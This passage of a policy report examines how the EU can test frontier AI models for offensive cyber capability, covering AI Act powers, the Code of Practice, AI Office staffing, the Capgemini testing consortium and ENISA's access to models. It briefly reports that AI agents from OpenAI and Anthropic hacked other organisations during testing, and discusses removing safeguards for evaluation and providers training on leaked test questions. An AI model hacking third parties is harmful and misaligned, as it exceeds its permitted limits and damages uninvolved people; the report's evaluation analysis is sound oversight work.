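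Ilves's diagnosis also implies that Europe should not rely on AISI. She calls for a secure European testing facility, and for arrangements with the US, the UK, Ukraine and other partners. She does not want Europe to abandon regulation or simply accept British results.

### What is different about cybersecurity

Several of these arguments apply to any AI risk. For example, errors also spread by citation in biology, and a regulator needs evidence on every subject it regulates. Other arguments carry a different weight in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders use the same models and race to find the same flaws.

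Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, explains that timing matters because a defender has to secure a large system, while an attacker needs only one hole. Defenders who get a much better model first can repair flaws before attackers can find them. He estimated that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was five to six months behind the strongest models that American companies had publicly released. A three-month delay would use up at least half of that lead.

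This is an argument for early access, which does not always require a European evaluator. European authorities who wanted a general warning that attacks were about to get easier were better off reading AISI's report on Mythos Preview, which came out quickly, than waiting months to run their own tests. But to find and repair flaws in European systems, they needed access to the model or a partner willing to share what it had found.

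Woodward and Rogoyski give a reason not to exaggerate the damage from either kind of delay. The AI-assisted campaigns observed up to August exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An organisation can fix those without knowing which model scores highest on a benchmark. AISI's Zero Energy results weaken this argument only slightly, because the models started inside the network.

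## What testing can EU law require?

EU law requires the companies that make the most capable AI models to test them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand access and run its own tests. However, companies do not have to wait for European test results before releasing a model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers a model that a company keeps in-house or shares only with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

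### What providers must test themselves

The main duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of such models to evaluate them with tools and protocols "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the Act's preamble names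 offensive cyber capabilities as one such risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

Article 55 does not specify how many attempts a model should get, how large its token budget should be, or what score is too high. A provider that tested with a small budget might therefore claim to have complied, while the AI Office could answer that the state of the art now requires a larger one.

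The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later but leaves Article 55 unchanged and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted during negotiations that those powers would remain intact.

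### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter calls for qualified independent external evaluators to test signatories' models, in addition to the signatories' own testing. Under Measure 7.4, signatories send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators along with the Model Report, in which a provider explains how it assessed and reduced a model's risks. The European Commission expects these reports to support the AI Office's work as a regulator.

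The Code allows a provider to skip external evaluation in two situations:

- The model is at least as safe as another model that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The provider searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A model with record cyber scores could hardly count as similarly safe to an older one. A shortage of evaluators is a more realistic excuse, especially for a model that only a well-secured laboratory should handle.

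Measure 7.4 is also subject to existing confidentiality obligations, which could keep AISI's unpublished findings from the AI Office. Where no such obligation applies, a provider that has received a report from AISI would have to pass it on to the AI Office, which has no right to request the results from AISI itself.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code does not require the evaluator to be European. An American company could probably satisfy it with a test by AISI or METR, so the Code may lead to more outside tests without reducing Europe's reliance on foreign testers.

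The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that do not sign the code of practice must show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. Signing does not prove compliance, because codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the July amendment. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

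The provider decides whether to release a model. CMS explains that a signatory may put a model on the EU market only if the assessment finds the systemic risk acceptable, but the provider carries out that assessment itself. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where EU law usually does not leave such decisions to companies. He proposes requiring official authorisation before models with systemic risk are released. That would guarantee a test before release, but it would keep a new defensive tool from European security teams until the authority had finished.

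### Who counts as qualified and independent?

Providers choose their own external evaluators under the Code, so the AI Office wants a way to judge those evaluators. It presented draft requirements to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. On 21 October it published a report on the discussion, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

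The AI Office proposes to score evaluators on qualification and independence. To be qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for and skill in running evaluations. For cybersecurity, that would mean knowing both how to attack a network and how to get a model to perform at its full ability. To be independent, they must be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

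Participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office reports both positive feedback and concerns, and says its views may change as the field develops. It may make only parts of the scoring system public.

Financial independence will be hard to score because the most experienced private testers often gained their experience by working with developers. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Excluding every firm that has worked with a developer would leave few candidates, but ignoring these relationships would let providers choose testers who hope for more business from them.

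### Embedded evaluation

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could study a model long before its release, or one the provider never intends to sell.

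The AI Office asks whether embedded evaluators should see:

- models that exist only inside the company
- training data
- records of how staff use the models and of incidents
- advance notice of new training methods

It has not decided whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, or who should settle a dispute if an evaluator wants to widen the investigation.

The rules for publishing evaluations are also undecided. The AI Office asks whether evaluators should be able to disclose what access a provider refused, and on what grounds and for how long a provider might delay or redact a report. It also asks whether a report should state when redacted material affects its conclusions, how to credit evaluators for confidential work, and whether the AI Office should grade evaluators itself.

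Redaction is especially difficult in cybersecurity. Publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but a provider could also cite this risk to hide an embarrassing result. If the AI Office received the full report and the public received a redacted one, the Office could check whether the redactions were justified.

The call creates no duty to accept embedded evaluators. For its own evaluations, however, the Commission can already demand access at employee level.

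### What the Commission can demand

The Commission enforces model providers' duties through the AI Office, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen of the Commission had said information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August.

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. The current text of the law, as given on the Commission's *Article 91* page, lets it ask providers for the documents they must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. For a cyber evaluation, it could ask for the token limit, the number of attempts and the records behind a published score.

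Article 92, in the European Commission's current text, gives the AI Office the power to evaluate a model. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds:

- The information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the Act.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

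EU regulators can investigate systemic risk without suspecting that the provider broke the law, so a strong result from AISI could help justify a European test of the same model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out how an evaluation works. When the European Commission demands access, it must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and it may set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

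These rules cover much of what AISI asked developers for in its first year. The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging, and a tester with access to the weights could also fine-tune the model. The regulation does not mention versions without safeguards, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Refusals would impede a test of what a model can do for an attacker, so the Commission has a good argument for having them removed.

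Access must also be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A provider could object to handing over model weights, its most valuable secret, for a cyber-range test that can be run over an ordinary online connection.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through public procurement. It must consider any contract an expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Experts must protect confidential information, and the provider may object to their appointment. The AI Office's draft scoring system does not apply to these appointments, since the Commission excluded them from the July workshop. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the experts to be European.

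Under the European Commission's *Article 93* text, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. This measure therefore legally depends on good testing. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and the text does not explicitly require an evaluation first. If a provider offers to reduce the systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

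In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement is apparent on first examination. This is the closest the law comes to a power to stop a release, and the Commission cannot use it just because nobody in Europe has tested the model.

A provider that refuses access, ignores a request or breaks the Act's rules, intentionally or negligently, risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

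The July amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems (finished products such as a chat assistant) when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model. The Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. It can use these powers to check compliance with the rules on systems, but not with the duty to test models. Article 101 also mentions periodic payments for model providers, but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or their size.

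### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, but the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the amended Act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", although the AI Office can fine it for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category of simple requests and obliges the provider to answer, so the title alone does not show whether the recipients could refuse.

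Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). Euronews covered the same subject in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms.

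| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | More than 30 companies received requests |
| Article 92 | Test a model or appoint experts to do so | None |
| Article 93 | Request risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Article 101 | Fine a provider | None |

ENISA's negotiated access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra does not count as a use of Article 92. Even without formal decisions, though, the powers may have affected how readily companies cooperate.

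### Models that are not on the open market

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, according to the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*.

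A restricted release can meet this definition, because the definition does not require sale to the general public. If an American provider, as part of its business, gives a model to a French bank, it has probably placed the model on the EU market. If it gives the model only to American firms for use in the United States, it probably has not. The answer is less clear when a multinational company receives the model in California and uses its results in Europe. CMS notes that the Act also applies when the "output produced by the AI system" is used in the EU, but this wording refers to systems, not models, so it is an uncertain basis for duties on a model's provider.

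The rule may discourage companies from sharing models with Europeans, because giving even one European partner free access could bring a model under the Act. Whether the Act applies therefore depends heavily on whether a model is available in the EU, but Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not say which model versions were available there.

Models used only internally are harder to classify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The unreleased models that found cryptographic weaknesses this autumn may therefore fall outside the Act.

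The Act's preamble partly supports the opposite view. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The preamble makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model in its European offices could therefore come under the Act without selling it to anyone. The argument is much weaker if the company uses the model only in California, because putting a system into service means first use in the EU.

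Farrell takes a broader view, arguing that the Act applies to a model planned for the EU market as early as pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because the preamble refers to risks along a model's "entire lifecycle". Article 55 also refers to risks from development, which supports his reading. But the authority would need to show that the company planned to release the model in the EU, and a preamble can guide how a law is interpreted but does not itself create duties.

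The October investigation could test these arguments. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing, so the harm arose before any customer used them in that setting. According to Constantin, lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies in these cases. The Commission may also struggle to find out what happens inside a laboratory. It has launched a tool for whistleblowers and reserves the right to interview company staff.

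### National security and foreign bans

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and leaves the member states' national security powers untouched. A cyber tool built only for an intelligence agency is outside the Act, but a commercial model that an army also buys remains covered for its civilian uses. Ordinary frontier models therefore remain under supervision, even if their cyber skills interest intelligence agencies. The Commission's powers over providers do not oblige a national security agency to share its classified test results.

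A foreign ban is a greater obstacle, because the Act has no exception for a provider whose home government forbids it to comply. If the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from a model and the Commission demanded access, the provider could break US law, risk an EU fine or leave the EU market. Most American companies would probably risk the fine, because wilful breaches of US export controls can be crimes. They could then ask for a reduction, since the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the amount. No EU court has decided such a case under the Act.

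An informal request is a weaker excuse for withholding a model. When the White House asked companies in September to hold models back from AISI, Britain had no law it could invoke in response. If the White House made the same request about the AI Office, a company that complied would be choosing to break EU law. The threat of a fine could help the company resist pressure from Washington.

The European Commission wants its planned guidance on access for European organisations to include contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority withdraws a model, but the guidance will not create new obligations for providers. The Commission could also restrict a model it was not allowed to test, if the legal conditions were met. It would still not know what the model could do, and the restriction would not stop attackers elsewhere from using it.

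In her article for CEPA, Ilves describes how the two legal systems can reinforce each other, with companies citing EU regulation as a reason to restrict access and Washington citing national security as a reason to keep it restricted. She proposes a classified or restricted testing route under the AI Act that would avoid broad public disclosure. The implementing regulation already protects business secrets and allows secure handling, but it has no procedure specifically for classified material. A dedicated route could reassure providers and security agencies, but it could not override a foreign ban.

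### Applying the rules to Mythos Preview

CMS sees little doubt that Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission could apparently designate it as one without testing it first, though CMS thinks this would be unproductive. Until August the Commission could only ask for access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials planned to visit San Francisco in late May to request it.

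After 2 August, a demand for access would have depended on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. CMS thinks the company could probably rely on the exception for research and development, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. CMS believes Project Glasswing is probably not such testing, but this is debatable because the partners used the model to find flaws in software that people depend on.

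If any partner received Mythos Preview for use in the EU, the Commission would have a stronger case that the AI Act applied. It could request the list of recipients and the test records, then use Article 92 to demand access to the model. Anthropic could grant access, or refuse and let the EU courts decide whether the Act applied. A court case might continue long after the model was no longer at the frontier.

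The Commission's legal position is much better for Mythos 5, because Europeans could use Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The Commission can demand access to Fable 5 and argue that Fable 5's safeguards would impede a cyber evaluation. If the argument succeeds, Anthropic would have to provide something close to Mythos 5.

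## What can European bodies already test for themselves?

By December 2026 the EU had staff, contractors and access to several frontier models, but it had published no cyber results comparable to AISI's. The most detailed public scores with a European contribution came from ExploitGym, the benchmark that Max Planck researchers built with American universities and companies.

| Body | Publicly known cyber testing | Results published by early December 2026 |
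|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Ran tests in the 2025 joint exercise | Pooled results for two unnamed open models |
| ENISA | Testing Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and a couple of Chinese open-weight models | None reported |
| Joint Research Centre | Broad study of Chinese, American and European models | None reported |
| CERT-EU | Built a system that finds and patches flaws | A description without figures |
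| Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy | Helped develop ExploitGym | Scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 |

### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen added that most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If she meant the safety unit's staff, the unit has more than 20 technical specialists, but they also have to cover other dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

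The Next Web reported that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. That team probably overlaps with the 40 people in the safety unit, so adding the two figures would count some people twice. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications to an "enforcement team" and says recruits will mainly join the safety unit or the unit for regulation and compliance. The 36 may therefore include lawyers from the compliance unit and leave out safety staff who do other work. Neither figure shows how many people can run a cyber evaluation.

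The AI Office hopes to recruit about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027, if the EU budget allows. That could roughly double the team of 36, but some of the recruits will be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The technical specialists are to develop benchmarks and carry out evaluations. The Commission wants ten kinds of technical specialist, and two of the descriptions mention cyber threats. One of these also includes experience in assessing offensive capability, the skill a cyber evaluation most needs.

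The terms may put off some good candidates. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, which rules out most British and American evaluators, who have the most experience with frontier models. *Getting frontier access*, Grimm's essay on how European governments could obtain the best models, also criticises the AI Office's rigid pay scales and months-long hiring. AISI, by contrast, can employ foreigners and pay more than the British government usually does.

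### The consortium that will build the AI Office's cyber tests

The AI Office is also buying expertise. In July 2025 it invited bids for six contracts worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Five of the contracts each cover one kind of risk, such as cyber offence, and the sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

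On 5 November 2026 Capgemini (2026), a French consulting and technology company, announced that the AI Office had chosen it to lead the consortium for cyber offence. Its partners are Wavestone, another French consultancy, and LNE, France's public laboratory for measurement and testing. Capgemini did not disclose the contract's value or length. The best indication of the value is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, which put the cyber contract at €2 million when the Commission was inviting bids.

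The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the notice that invited the bids, sets out what the contractors must deliver:

- a model of the risk, with scenarios and thresholds, developed in workshops with the AI Office
- new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use
- a way to fit existing public evaluations into the same risk model
- a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments
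- complex evaluations on request, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with a model's help
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing methods

The risk model is meant to link a test score to possible harm. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation firm EquiStamp, worked with the EU and British governments on their approaches to AI. He told Axios in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that researchers start with historical data about a threat and then measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

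Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal group has a 20% chance of getting into a hospital's network, a 30% chance of then reaching the important systems and a 50% chance of disabling them before anyone intervenes. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. If an AI model raises the middle figure to 90%, the overall chance triples to 9%, though getting in remains the group's main obstacle. A strong result on a range like Zero Energy, where the models started inside the network, bears mostly on that middle step. With a risk model of this kind, the AI Office could base a threshold on the likely harm instead of choosing an arbitrary score.

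Private tools would give the AI Office tasks that providers have not seen and could not train for. The Office would also no longer have to choose between public benchmarks and another laboratory's unpublished ones. A reporting template that requires details such as the token budget and the number of attempts should make results easier to compare.

However, the procurement was slow. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, more than 14 months before Capgemini's announcement. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown about eightfold in that time. The Commission may have awarded the contract before Capgemini announced it, but the companies had to bid before Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra existed. The consortium will have to design its tasks for much stronger models than the bidders could have tried.

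Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, suggests that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before highly capable models enter the EU market. The contract cannot impose such audits, because the AI Act does not require providers to wait for the AI Office's test. But the contract could make a future requirement more practical, since the AI Office would have a method and people ready to apply it.

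### Is Capgemini independent enough?

Capgemini also does business with companies whose models the AI Office supervises. On 6 February 2026 it announced an expanded partnership with Google Cloud to speed up AI adoption, and five days later a partnership with Microsoft to provide "sovereignty" services, which are meant to give clients more control over their technology. Google and Microsoft have both signed the Code of Practice as model providers.

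Capgemini's revenue in 2025 was €22.5 billion. A €2 million contract would be less than 0.01% of that, even if Capgemini kept all the money and received it in one year. Its partnerships with Google and Microsoft are probably worth far more. This gives the company a commercial reason to avoid a dispute with either partner, though it doesn't mean that its testers would soften a bad result.

Capgemini might score poorly on independence under the AI Office's draft criteria if it evaluated Google's or Microsoft's models, depending on the terms of its partnerships with those companies. But the criteria do not apply to Capgemini's work for the Commission.

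For a formal evaluation under Article 92, the Commission would have to consider such contracts but could still appoint the firm. For a Google or Microsoft model, it would be safer for LNE or AI Office staff to run the test with the consortium's tools.

Capgemini would still know the private test questions. If the questions reached a provider, even by accident, the provider could train its models to answer them, and later scores would be misleading. The AI Office should therefore require Capgemini to separate the people who write the tests from those who work with AI companies.

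The consortium members' other EU contracts are less worrying. Consultancy.eu's *EC selects Capgemini, Airbus Protect, PwC and Nviso to secure European institutions* (2025) reports that the four companies won a four-year contract to help protect 71 EU institutions, bodies and agencies. Wavestone is helping to build a platform for ENISA where companies will file reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products (Wavestone, 2026). These contracts give the firms a financial interest in pleasing the EU rather than an AI company, and suggest that EU institutions already trust both firms with sensitive work.

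### What ENISA is testing

ENISA has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA's first known OpenAI model was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had before it received GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. CERT-EU describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model with a similar name, as a version trained further for defensive work such as reverse engineering. OpenAI gave that model only to verified defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber probably has a similar purpose, so ENISA's early experience was probably with a tool for defenders.

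Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and that Anthropic's programme had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO. ENISA therefore seems to have joined as one of many defenders, not as a regulator with special access.

Within the limits of defensive use, ENISA could still give Mythos 5 the source code of software that European governments rely on, check which of the flaws it reports are false alarms, and measure how quickly staff can repair the real ones. Having the model attack a simulated network would reveal more about the danger it poses, but whether that counts as defensive use depends on the wording of the agreement. The undisclosed safeguard settings could also limit such a test.

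The Anthropic model that ENISA is known to have is also out of date, and there is no public confirmation that the agency has since received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

ENISA (2026) published its view on cybersecurity and frontier AI in July, before it had access to Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the paper cannot contain ENISA's own findings on either model. By early December, no results from ENISA's tests of the two models were public.

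ENISA and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have both had access to GPT-6 Astra. AISI published its full paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on 1 December, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though AISI is an experienced laboratory and had access before release. ENISA's lack of published results therefore does not prove that its work is going badly. But without those results, European authorities still need AISI's figures if they want a public measurement of GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack a network.

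AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. ENISA could help fill this gap because it has models from three leading American companies and could give them all the same tasks. The comparison would be fair only if the models had similar safeguard settings and token budgets.

The shared testing platform that ENISA is building with the Joint Research Centre (JRC) is due by the end of 2026. It will let organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health try AI tools on mock networks. The platform is not for compliance checks, but EU evaluators could later adapt a mock hospital network to test how well a model attacks hospitals, which would save them the time needed to build a realistic one themselves.

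### Chinese models that anyone can download

On 9 October Stanciuc reported that ENISA and the JRC were both testing Chinese open-weight models. Neither had spoken publicly about this work before. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, said his agency was testing a couple. The JRC's tests are part of a wider study of the capabilities, limitations and risks of Chinese, American and European models.

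The JRC did not seek permission from the Chinese companies. It hosts the models itself on secure machines, so the developers cannot see the test questions or withdraw the models halfway through. A tester can also train an open-weight model further to weaken its refusals. Open weights therefore give an EU laboratory much of the access that AISI has to request from the makers of closed models, whose weights stay on servers the companies own or choose.

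Besides permission to test a model, a laboratory needs powerful servers and expertise. Mistral's new Large 4, which the French company calls the strongest open-weight model from outside China, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte of memory before the model processes any text. Designing and checking the tests also takes as much skill as it would for a closed model.

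A second Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's study. ENISA's tests may be closer to a cyber evaluation, but the agency has not published the tasks or results.

European authorities have a practical reason to study these models, because European companies use them. Stanciuc mentions a report that a large German technology firm had dropped Mistral's models for Chinese ones. Such a firm needs to know whether a model writes insecure code, is easy to manipulate, or can attack other networks.

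Open-weight models are also the best available models for learning how to run evaluations. AISI and CAISI have both published results for GLM-5.2, and some of the tasks CAISI used are public. An EU laboratory could run GLM-5.2 on those tasks, compare its score with CAISI's and investigate any difference. If its score were much lower, its setup would probably be at fault. It could then correct the setup before testing a closed model that is available for only a few days.

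### How much warning open-weight models give

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months applied throughout that period, the best closed models could complete tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as those the best open-weight models could. Testing only open-weight models would therefore understate what the strongest models can do.

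Tests of open-weight models would also give no advance warning, because attackers can download the models as soon as testers can. Such tests can show which abilities are now available to everyone, with no company able to block suspicious users. The results would help in deciding how quickly organisations must install patches, but would come too late to prepare before the abilities became available.

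A test of a closed model can provide that time. Suppose open-weight models lag by *L* days, the tester waits *D* days for access to a new closed model, and testing and reporting take *T* days. Defenders then receive the warning

*L* − *D* − *T*

days before they should expect a similar open-weight model. The table uses Epoch AI's lag, about 183 to 213 days, and the longest possible wait for ENISA in each case. It leaves out *T*, so the real warning would be shorter.

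| Starting point | ENISA's wait | Days left before a similar open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Up to 7 days | 176 to 206 |
| Release of Mythos 5 | Up to 93 days | 90 to 120 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | Up to 156 days, until access to Mythos 5 | 27 to 57 |

The third row is the most troubling because, by the time ENISA could test a Mythos model, Europe had lost most of the time it might have had to prepare for abilities like those of Mythos Preview. AISI's April report had given only a general warning.

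The lag also varies by model and by task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on its cyber ranges. With a lag of four months, a similar open-weight model would have appeared before the 156 days were over. The calculation also leaves out attackers who bypass a closed model's safeguards or steal the model, and so would not have to wait for an open-weight version.

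### National institutes and researchers

Germany's National Security Council announced on 8 June that it would set up an AI Security Institute. Grimm, who reported the plan the next day, wants it to copy AISI's freedom to pay well and hire foreigners. He cites SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, as a domestic precedent because a special law gave it more flexible hiring and finance rules. The institute will need staff, secure computers and agreements with AI companies before it can test a closed model.

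Grimm sees such institutes mainly as a way for European governments to obtain frontier models for their own security agencies and armed forces. That could help an evaluator, because a company may take more interest in a government that is also a customer. It could also create a conflict, because if the German institute published an embarrassing test result, it might jeopardize the supply of models to other parts of the government. Germany could reduce this conflict by having one body negotiate purchases and another publish evaluations.

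Germany's existing cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had not tested Mythos Preview in April. Its knowledge of German government networks would still help in choosing realistic tasks, whether the BSI or the new institute runs the tests.

France's national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, links existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the laboratory LNE. LNE is also part of the Capgemini consortium, which connects INESIA directly to the AI Office's future cyber tests. A published test of a frontier model is stronger evidence of ability than INESIA's advice to other evaluators or France's seat in the international network.

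Researchers have come closer to that standard than public authorities have, because ExploitGym produced scores for named models. The Max Planck team's work shows that Europeans can help design a demanding test, but the team relied on the companies' help, so it has not shown that Europeans can run one on a restricted model by themselves. ExploitGym also measures only one skill, turning known flaws into working exploits, so it cannot replace a cyber range, where a model has to find its own way through a network.

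CERT-EU's system for finding flaws worked on real applications and needed no special access to models. If CERT-EU published how many applications it tested, how many reported flaws were real and how much each search cost, the EU would have its first detailed public measurement of what AI can do for its own defenders.

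## What staff, money, equipment and access would an independent European evaluator need?

A European evaluator that tested only cybersecurity would cost about €27 million a year, according to the estimate below, and staff would be the largest expense. The money would pay for specialists, computing, private tests and a secure site. It could not guarantee access to a model before release, because American companies decide who gets that access and the US government sometimes intervenes.

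### The budgets of AISI and CAISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million a year, or about €76 million at £1 = €1.15. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2026). They work on biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cybersecurity, so a body that tested only cyber ability could be much smaller. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

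AISI's funding is fairly secure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it was to receive £240 million under the government's 2025 spending plans. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, but did not specify the number of years it would cover.

CAISI has much less money than AISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million (€13 million at $1 = €0.87), part of it a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, close to what AISI has. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can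 certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

Their published work reflects the difference. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 used public benchmarks, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 used AISI's cyber range. A budget like CAISI's can therefore pay for useful comparisons, but it leaves little for building new test networks. CAISI may also do classified work.

### People who understand both attack and machine learning

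An evaluator needs security specialists to design realistic attacks and to notice when a model has succeeded through an unrealistic shortcut. It also needs machine-learning engineers to tell whether an attempt failed because of the model's limits or a badly built scaffold.

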